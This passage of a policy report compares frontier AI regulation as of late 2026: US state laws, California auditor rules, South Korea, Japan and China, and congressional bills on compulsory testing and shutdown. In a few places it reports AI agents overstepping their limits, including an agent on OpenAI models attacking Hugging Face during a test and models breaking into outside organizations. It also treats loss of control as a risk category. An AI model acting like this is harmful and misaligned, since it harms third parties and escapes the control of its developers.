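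An audit of this kind should catch a company that publishes an impressive framework and ignores it, which California has no routine way to detect under SB 53. The audit will be less useful when the framework commits the company to little. If a company never says at what level of hacking ability it would stop, an auditor can't report that it failed to stop there. The usefulness of the Illinois audit therefore depends on the quality of the frameworks, and none of the three laws sets a minimum standard for them.

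The GW Regulatory Studies Center sees the three laws as apparently coordinated: California's covers transparency, New York's adds an oversight office, and Illinois's adds audits. Since the laws cover mostly the same companies, the strictest rule on each point may become the national practice. For example, a developer that must report to New York within 72 hours gains little by waiting 15 days to tell California. KPMG (2026) raises the possibility of a "de facto" national standard, and OpenAI has endorsed the idea, which it calls "reverse federalism".

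The centre also finds that the three laws together bring American regulation closer to the EU's AI Act. This is true of the safety frameworks and incident reports, which resemble those in the Code of Practice, but the states' enforcement powers are much weaker. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, order changes or take the model off the market, whereas none of the three state laws provides for government testing of models. The AI Act's compute threshold is also ten times lower.

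Other states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. But an executive order of December 2025 discouraged state regulation of AI, and Congress could override the state laws. SB 53 also allows California to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own, as long as the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

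### California's auditing laws

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. They regulate who may carry out an audit but do not require any developer to have one, despite the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The article quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that industry should not simply "grade its own homework", the same complaint Rishi Sunak had made three years earlier.

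Under AB 1405, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state from 1 January 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that auditors may not have a financial or other interest that would impair their objectivity, evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the same subject at the audited company in the previous twelve months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the state recognizes qualified bodies as Independent Verification Organizations. Developers have some reason to hire an auditor, because an audit can help reduce their liability if their AI causes harm.

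The rule against auditors evaluating their own work addresses a risk in the White House accord of September 2026, whose auditors may help write standards and then judge companies by them. But the rule covers only audits connected with California law, so it may not reach audits under the accord or the Illinois statute. For now, Illinois will require audits without a registration system like California's, and California will not require audits.

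On 18 September Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing verification bodies inside frontier companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". It convened a group of experts to propose changes to the state's AI safety laws, and Newsom published the results on 18 November.

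The proposals, described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), would change SB 53 by having the state set baseline safety standards instead of letting companies write their own. Developers would need independent testing throughout training, development and release. They would also have to report more incidents and prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, and such limits would regulate how a company develops a model as well as how much compute it uses.

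Two of these proposals, outside assessment and the ability to shut a model down, were in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. He said then that regulation must rest on evidence, and the summer's break-ins provided some. The proposals are also stronger than SB 1047 in that the state itself could order a shutdown. In its October letter, Anthropic had asked for a court to make such decisions.

None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Wiener predicted in February that mandatory audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

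## South Korea, Japan and China: three other choices

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, three weeks after California's SB 53, and uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that sets no threshold and requires no tests. China has required tests before release since 2023 but does not use training compute to decide who must take them.

### How South Korea set its threshold

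South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, after a committee merged nineteen bills into one. The chairman of the committee that sent it to the final vote said lawmakers could amend any unfinished parts later. Article 32 imposes safety duties on AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level that the government sets by decree.

The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, published a draft decree on 8 September 2025. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025), and let the minister announce further criteria based on the state of the technology and the degree of risk. The president signed the final decree on 21 January 2026, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026).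 By then the further criteria were part of the decree itself. A filing by a software lobby group, BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), explains that a system must meet three conditions at once:

- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it applies state-of-the-art AI technology;
- it risks broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

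The European Commission can add a model that falls below the EU's compute threshold. South Korea's two extra conditions can only remove systems, so an efficient model like DeepSeek-V3 stays outside Article 32 however capable it is. The second condition does remove models above 10^26 operations once they are no longer state of the art, while the EU leaves such cases to its rebuttal procedure.

The conditions other than compute make it harder for a developer to know whether it is covered. A developer can calculate its own training compute, but whether its technology is state of the art depends on what its competitors have released. The third condition is also slightly circular, because Article 32 requires a risk assessment only from developers it covers, and a developer has to assess the risk to find out whether it is covered.

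The ministry explained the number in a press release on the November version of the draft, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave two reasons, regulatory trends abroad and advances in AI technology. Its foreign examples were an American standard of 10^26, California's law and the EU's 10^25. The ministry named no danger that begins at 10^26 and did not explain why it preferred the American figure to the European one. (The English translation at one point gives the threshold as operations per second, but the attached summary of the decree correctly gives a total.)

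The timing of the borrowing looks rather odd. President Trump had revoked the order that introduced the number more than seven months before the September draft appeared, and Governor Newsom did not sign SB 53 until three weeks after it. The number had also been chosen with the models of 2023 in mind.

Borrowing lets a company that already counts its operations for California reuse most of that work in South Korea. The higher number also suited a ministry that described its approach as promoting AI first and regulating only as much as necessary. No Korean model had come close to 10^26 operations, so any burden would fall on foreign developers.

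### Who was covered

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the Act took effect, the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Yet the research group Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10^26 operations and that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26. These outside estimates could be far off. If they are roughly right, both models met the compute condition, so the government must have thought that each failed one of the other two.

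Officials also called the frontier AI safety duties the world's first to be written into law. That claim is doubtful, because the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had applied since August 2025 and SB 53 was already in force.

The Act's rule on local representatives probably affected more frontier developers in its first year than the compute threshold did. A foreign AI company with no office in South Korea must appoint a representative there if it had at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) in revenue the previous year, at least 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day. A large American chatbot company could easily meet this entity-based trigger without training a model with anywhere near 10^26 operations.

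### The Korean safety duties

A company covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the minister the results of this work. It does not need approval to train or release a model, and Article 32 does not give the government a right to test one. The Act does give South Korea's AI Safety Institute a legal basis, which neither the British nor the American institute has.

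The details were still unsettled in August 2026, when the ministry consulted on a binding notice about how to comply. The draft counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, but lets a developer exclude computation that did not materially improve the system's performance. If a company substantially modifies someone else's AI and the AI becomes covered as a result, the company takes on all the duties.

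BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, made a good point when it objected that the draft does not define a substantial modification. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and a customer adds 2 × 10^24 by fine-tuning it, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the other conditions are met and the change counts as substantial, the customer has to assess risks from the original training, which it may know almost nothing about, while the original developer has no duties under Article 32. Yet the customer contributed only 2% of the compute, far below the one-third share in the European guidelines.

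BSA's complaint about deadlines is weaker. The draft requires a first report within 24 hours of learning of an incident. An account of the initial response is due within seven days of that report, and an account of the cause, damage and preventive measures is due within fifteen days of it. BSA contrasts the 24 hours with the longer periods in the EU and California. But for the most serious cases, the deadline is 24 hours in California and two days under the EU's Code of Practice.

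The draft is less clear about what companies would have to report. It refers to harm to fundamental rights, which in the Korean constitution include privacy, reputation and property. BSA fears that companies would have to report trivial errors, such as an inaccurate answer. But a broad definition might cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which California's law did not.

### Fines and the grace period

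The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300, roughly a fiftieth of California's maximum. The ministry can fine a company directly for failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, or for not appointing a required representative. Chambers and Partners do not list a breach of the safety duties among the violations it can fine directly. For such a breach, the ministry must first issue a corrective order, and can fine the company only if it disobeys. The ministry can also order a company to suspend a service, which would worry a frontier developer far more than the fine.

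In the November press release, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year for fines. It also suspended most investigations for that time, so ordinary enforcement could begin in late January 2027 at the earliest. Officials told reporters that they might extend the grace period. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* notes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. A lawmaker had proposed postponing the Act's enforcement by three years, but her bill failed in committee.

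In March 2026 the ministry convened a working group to propose improvements to the Act. BSA, which is taking part, expects the group to consider whether training compute is still the right criterion. Some critics had rejected the criterion from the start. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation of technology, listed compute thresholds among the Act's "blunt obligations" and called for oversight based on how systems perform. The government thought the threshold covered no one, so it has placed very little burden on developers so far, and its first year provides little evidence of whether it selects the right models.

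### Japan's law without duties

Japan has considered stricter rules for frontier models than those in its present law. In February 2024 a working group of the governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a law under which the government would have designated developers of large foundation models. Designated developers would have had to test their models for dangerous abilities, with outside help, and report their compliance to the government. These duties closely followed the White House commitments of July 2023, but with penalties added. The outline referred to models above a certain scale but left that scale to be decided later.

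Japan's government took a different approach. In February 2025, an expert panel advised it to rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, and to legislate only where these would not be enough. Criminal, copyright and data-protection law already covered many of the harms people feared from AI. The government also worried that Japan lagged behind other countries in developing and using the technology, and strict rules for frontier developers seemed likely to make this worse.

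The resulting AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, mostly gives tasks to the state. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters led by the prime minister and requires the government to adopt a national plan and write guidelines that reflect international norms. Companies are supposed to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act contains no fines for those that don't. It imposes no special duties on frontier developers, so it needs no compute threshold to identify them.

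Under Article 16, the government looks into cases in which improper development or use of AI has harmed people's rights. It can then give the companies involved guidance and advice, and inform the public. Informing the public could in principle include naming a company, which may deter a firm that depends on Japanese business customers. But a company that ignored the advice would not be violating the Act, and the government would need another law to stop it. These powers are also most useful after something has gone wrong.

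Japan has had an AI Safety Institute (AISI) since February 2024. Japan AISI's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026) groups the institute's main activities under evaluation methods and guides, standards and conformity assessment, international cooperation, and work with industry and society. The institute's guides explain, for example, how a company can red-team its own AI system. The institute is not a regulator, and no Japanese law requires developers to give it unreleased models. The British and American institutes are in a similar position, but Japan's has put more of its effort into helping companies test their own systems.

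Japan and South Korea differed little in what they legally required of frontier developers in 2026. Japan had no binding safety duties, and the South Korean government believed that its own duties applied to no existing model. The difference will grow if South Korea decides that a model meets its criteria, because the ministry could then demand the developer's risk assessments without a new law.

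### China's assessment and filing before release

China's rules are based on how a service might affect public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and six other bodies issued interim measures on generative AI in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", meaning services that could influence what people think or help them organize. The measures set no threshold for users or operations, and in practice the regulator has applied the requirement to public chatbots generally.

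A small chatbot trained with 10^23 operations may therefore have to pass the assessment, while a model a thousand times larger does not have to if its developer uses it only for research. The measures exempt generative AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exemption covers the stage at which the American models broke into outside organizations in July 2026.

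The procedure that developed under these measures begins with a self-assessment, in which the provider tests its model, checks its training data and writes a report. It sends the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, together with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions. Officials review the documents and try the model themselves before passing the case to the national regulator. If the regulator is satisfied, the service receives a filing number and appears on a public list. The provider files the algorithm separately. A company whose product only calls a model that has already been through the process can usually register with the provincial office instead.

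By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing, whereas most of the Western schemes are expected to cover a dozen or so developers. China has made testing compulsory for these services, and it did not need to calculate training compute to decide which ones to cover.

A company cannot lawfully open a covered service to the public until it has completed the "filing" process, and officials can demand changes before then. Although the name suggests simple notification, the process is in effect a licensing requirement for public release, but not for training.

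### What the Chinese tests measure

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, sets out the tests. It is formally a recommended standard, but providers have a strong reason to follow it because it describes what an acceptable assessment looks like. It grew out of a technical document of February 2024 that contained the same basic scheme of three question sets:

| Question set | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
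|---|---|---|---|
| General test of answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

For the general test, human reviewers check a sample of answers, and the provider repeats the check with keywords and with an automatic classifier. The third set sensibly includes questions on China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass by having its model refuse everything that sounds political.

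The questions cover 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy and reputation. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in services with special safety needs, such as medical ones.

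None of the 31 risks involves a model's ability to break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. The 2024 document advised providers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help to make malware and weapons, but it set no test or pass rate for these abilities. Adding such questions to the present sets would not be enough, because a 90% pass rate allows 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. A regulator may tolerate that for defamation, but even one correct answer about a pathogen could be too many.

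### Compute in a future Chinese AI law

China has no general AI law, but some proposals for one would take compute into account. In March 2024 a group of legal scholars published a draft that would impose stricter safety duties on "critical AI". This category included foundation models that reached an unspecified level of computing power, number of parameters or scale of use.

That September, an official technical committee on cybersecurity standards made a similar proposal in its AI Safety Governance Framework. It recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities passed a certain threshold, as well as those used in particular sectors, and requiring protection throughout their life. The framework is not binding, and it too gives no number for the threshold. Both Chinese proposals combine compute with other criteria, as South Korea later did, but they would let a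 system qualify on the other criteria alone, so a powerful model trained with little compute could still be included.

A second version of the framework, from September 2025, put more emphasis on loss of control and on the misuse of AI for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 include a general provision for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Neither text changed the filing procedure to include a test for severe risks.

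In 2026, therefore, such testing in China was mainly voluntary and done by developers and research institutes. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, had published evaluations of Chinese and foreign models in 2025 that covered hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. So China had people who could do this work, but a developer could complete its filing without consulting them.

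## Bills in Congress that would make testing compulsory

Executive Order 14409 leaves American developers free to refuse a government test. In the second half of 2026, members of Congress wrote several bills that would make some form of outside testing compulsory. Most of these bills would also let an official stop a dangerous model. None had become law by early December.

### Why support for compulsory rules grew

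Compulsory testing had supporters well before 2026. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models around the time of the Bletchley summit, according to CSIS. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Department of Energy test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations before its release. Developers would have had to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Secretary could have proposed a new threshold, but only Congress could have adopted it.

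The Trump administration was then mostly trying to override state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the mood changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and its hacking abilities. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

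Seven weeks later, on 23 July, they introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* praised the speed. OpenAI had just disclosed that an agent running on its models had attacked Hugging Face. Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The attack explains the bill's urgency better than the idea behind it, which was already in the June draft.

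The companies were also asking for rules. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint that included a testing requirement, and on 9 September it called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November, when he outlined a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), it would require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

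Amodei welcomed the September White House accord but argued that a single company backing out of its promises could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, said in October that a company that puts safety first risks falling behind the others, which makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain. A law that binds every competitor would reduce that risk.

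### The proposals compared

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the proposals: the SAFE AI Act, Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The table also includes the original FRONTIER Act, two narrower House bills and a draft that Anthropic has circulated to lawmakers.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who tests | Who may block a model, and how | Time limits | State law |
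|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Frontier models, no number reported | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary, if a release seems unacceptably dangerous | Emergency powers almost at once, most duties after 18 months | States may set stricter rules |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Advanced models, no number reported | Independent verification organizations | Government, by withholding approval | Approval needed before release, no review period reported | Stronger state laws remain |
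| FRONTIER Act, July version (Obernolte, Trahan) | Over 10^26 operations, with outside verification only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Private verifiers licensed by Commerce | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk | Verifier's report at least every six months | Bars new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
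| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Advanced models, no number reported | Independent verification organizations | Government, procedure not reported | None reported | Stronger state laws remain, weaker ones fall |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | "Covered" models, under Commerce rules | NSA | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | No effect reported |
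| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Over $100 million in training compute and at least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year | No testing duty reported | Homeland Security Department, by shutdown order after an incident | Incident reports within 15 days | No effect reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Very large models, if the developer has over $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research | Developers, plus outside evaluators registered with Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Overrides some laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

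The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026) would require any developer above California's threshold of 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Developers that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. Developers in the highest tier would have to retain a licensed verifier.

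Under the FRONTIER Act, a company must meet both money tests to enter a tier. A start-up that had spent $12 billion and earned $1 billion would need an audit but no verifier. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) takes the coverage rule in Anthropic's draft from the company's June policy framework. That rule requires a company to meet only one of its money tests, so it would cover a heavily funded start-up with no revenue, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in the lowest tier.

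The Commerce Department could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be dangerous, officials would have to wait for Congress to amend the law.

Coverage under the AI Kill Switch Act depends only on how much money a system earns. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the operator must have earned the $500 million from the system in the previous year. A newly released model has not yet earned anything, so the bill might not cover it for months, unless officials treated successive models behind one product as the same system.

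The two bills of 23 July also differ in how they would apply to the Hugging Face attack, which gave them urgency. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control as a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours. California's law did not require this. The Kill Switch Act covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems offered to third parties. The attack began in a test, with an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it.

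### Testing models or checking companies

The July FRONTIER Act would create a system closer to continuous supervision than to pre-deployment testing. A licensed verifier would judge whether a company's safety framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. The verifier would report on a schedule, so a company could release a model between reports. If a model's new abilities invalidated an earlier finding, the verifier would have seven days to tell the company and the government.

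The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. A verifier might therefore have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic, with no reliable estimate of either. A very useful model could also pass with more risk than a less useful one.

The SAFE AI Act would give this judgement to the government, whose evaluators would test models before companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government standards. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models improve or on the resources used to develop them. Training compute is presumably one of those resources. If so, CAISI could require a ceiling on compute, whereas existing laws use compute only to decide who has duties.

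### The power to stop a model

Of these proposals, the MONITOR Act is the closest to licensing in the strict sense, because it would require companies to get approval for each advanced model before release. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

The July FRONTIER Act would let companies release models without approval, but the Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary would have to put the facts and reasons for it in writing. The order would have to state the criteria for lifting it and any correction that would remove the danger. Commerce's June letter about Claude Fable 5 took effect just as quickly, with much less explanation.

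Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop a model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed caused harm on that scale.

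Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is now. Commerce got Fable 5 withdrawn in an afternoon, which supports his argument as far as speed goes but also shows why a company would want a judge involved.

Anthropic's position seems to have changed after Politico published the draft on 16 October. The draft would override some state laws, but Amodei's November outline would let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum. The outline would also let the government block a model whose abilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, which seems an easier condition to meet than the draft's.

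### A review under the American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would require a review much like the voluntary NSA review under Executive Order 14409. MeriTalk describes the main steps, and a hypothetical case can show their timing.

Under the bill, the developer of a covered model would give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

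The first 30 days end on 31 March. By then the testers have found that the model can sometimes break into a well-defended network, but they do not know how reliably. The NSA extends the review to 30 April.

If the NSA finishes on 20 April, it might recommend a stronger filter against hacking requests and a release limited at first to vetted customers. The developer would generally have to carry out these recommendations before deploying the model. If that took a week, it could release the model on 27 April, eight weeks after submission.

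If the NSA hasn't finished testing by 30 April, the developer may release the model, even if the tests so far have gone badly. The Commerce Department would need some other power to stop the release.

This default protects companies from an agency that never answers. Similarly, under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must notify the authorities and wait, usually for 30 days, and may complete the deal if nobody challenges it in that time. But when the authorities ask for more documents, the second waiting period normally starts only once the companies have supplied them. The NSA would need a rule like that, or a developer could use up much of the 60 days by answering slowly.

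The developer would also need a new review before deploying a substantially modified version. If the developer made such a change every two months and the NSA always used its extension, the model would be under review almost all year. The time spent under review would therefore depend largely on how the Commerce Department defined a substantial modification.

### Objections and the sponsors' replies

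Critics of AI regulation often say that it favours the largest firms. Compliance costs about the same however many customers a company has, so it takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. An established company can also ask for rules it already follows, leaving its rivals to pay to catch up. Anthropic already assesses the risks of its internal models and works with evaluators who have inside access, according to InfoCom. A law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft reads as though the company put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

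The sponsors reply that their bills exempt small companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes a supporter who says that tying coverage to large research investments spares smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". The exemption answers the objection for universities and most start-ups. It is a weaker answer for a challenger that has just grown large enough to compete with the leaders, because the company would take on the heaviest duties at that point. But such a company would have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so it could probably afford a verifier.

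Developers fear that delays will lose them weeks of sales, so the time limit in Gottheimer's bill matters to them. Supporters of strict rules fear that the duties will begin too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, which would be December 2028 if it became law in June 2027. The July FRONTIER Act might be no faster. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers, and the largest developers would have until a year after the first licence was issued to hire a verifier.

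President Trump's main argument for lighter rules is that China could catch up. Amodei responds that the United States should keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and protect American models from theft and distillation. The United States would then have enough of a lead to develop its models more carefully. This plan depends on effective export controls, and their recent record is poor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, helped supply restricted chips to China.

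The objection applies more strongly to some proposals than to others. A 60-day NSA review would delay a model's release, but its developer could keep training the next one. Amodei's waiting period would slow research, because a company would have to wait two or three months before using its best model to build a better one. UK AISI has found that recent Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, so the wait could use up a good part of the lead if Chinese developers did not wait too.

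Government capacity is a more practical problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the testing requirement in OpenAI's blueprint would be binding only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with new models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) puts CAISI's appropriation at $15 million and says the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year, with higher pay for technical experts. Congress would still have had to appropriate that money separately.

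Private verifiers would leave less work for the government. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that fixed rules would soon be out of date. He wants competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". But the July FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. The main thing holding them accountable would be the threat of losing their licences.

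Gottheimer thinks that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The Institute for Security and Technology also suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover. This argument is persuasive, but only if Congress pays for the staff.

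### Prospects in the new Congress

Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Ted Lieu, the Democratic sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, wants it passed before then. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). But Lieu's bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

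Democrats won both chambers in November and will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The poll is little evidence of their views on testing models, because the question combined AI with data centres and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres.

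Maria Cantwell, who may return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has released a plan that includes continuous testing by government and independent experts, and independent audits before a covered model's release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to go further. He plans to reintroduce a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and suspend advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will therefore have to agree among themselves before they negotiate with Republicans.

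State law may be the hardest point in that bargain. The June draft would have overridden state rules for three years, and safety groups opposed it for that reason. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Trahan's revised bill and the SAFE AI Act would both keep stronger state laws. Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The change to Trahan's bill may be why Obernolte, her Republican partner, was not a sponsor of the new version in early December, although the two were still talking.

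Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats will need at least four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, so a veto of the SAFE or MONITOR Act seems likely. He might find it harder to refuse the narrower American AI Security Act, which builds on a review that his own order created, has a Republican sponsor, and lets a company go ahead if the government is late. Congress could also attach such a measure to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto.

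## How well training compute identifies the models that matter

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would put a threshold of 10^26 operations into federal law, almost three years after President Biden's order introduced the number. Officials chose both this threshold and Europe's 10^25 without determining where danger begins. The best way to judge either threshold is to look at which models it covers.

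### Three models and three numbers

DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 4 each fall into a different legal bracket. DeepSeek and Meta published their models' parameter and token counts, so anyone can calculate the training compute. xAI was much vaguer about Grok 4, so Epoch AI used the company's public statements to estimate that training took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $490 million. At the speed implied by the European Commission's H100 example, those hours come to about 4.3 × 10^26 operations, reasonably close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26.

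| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | About 5 × 10^26 |
| Above 10^23: EU duties on documentation, copyright and training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^25: EU duties on evaluation, risk, incidents and security | No | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^26: Californian transparency and incident reports, plus a safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | No | No | Yes |

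All three models came out before these duties took effect, so the table treats each as if it were a new release. It leaves out South Korea, where officials believed the law covered no existing model.

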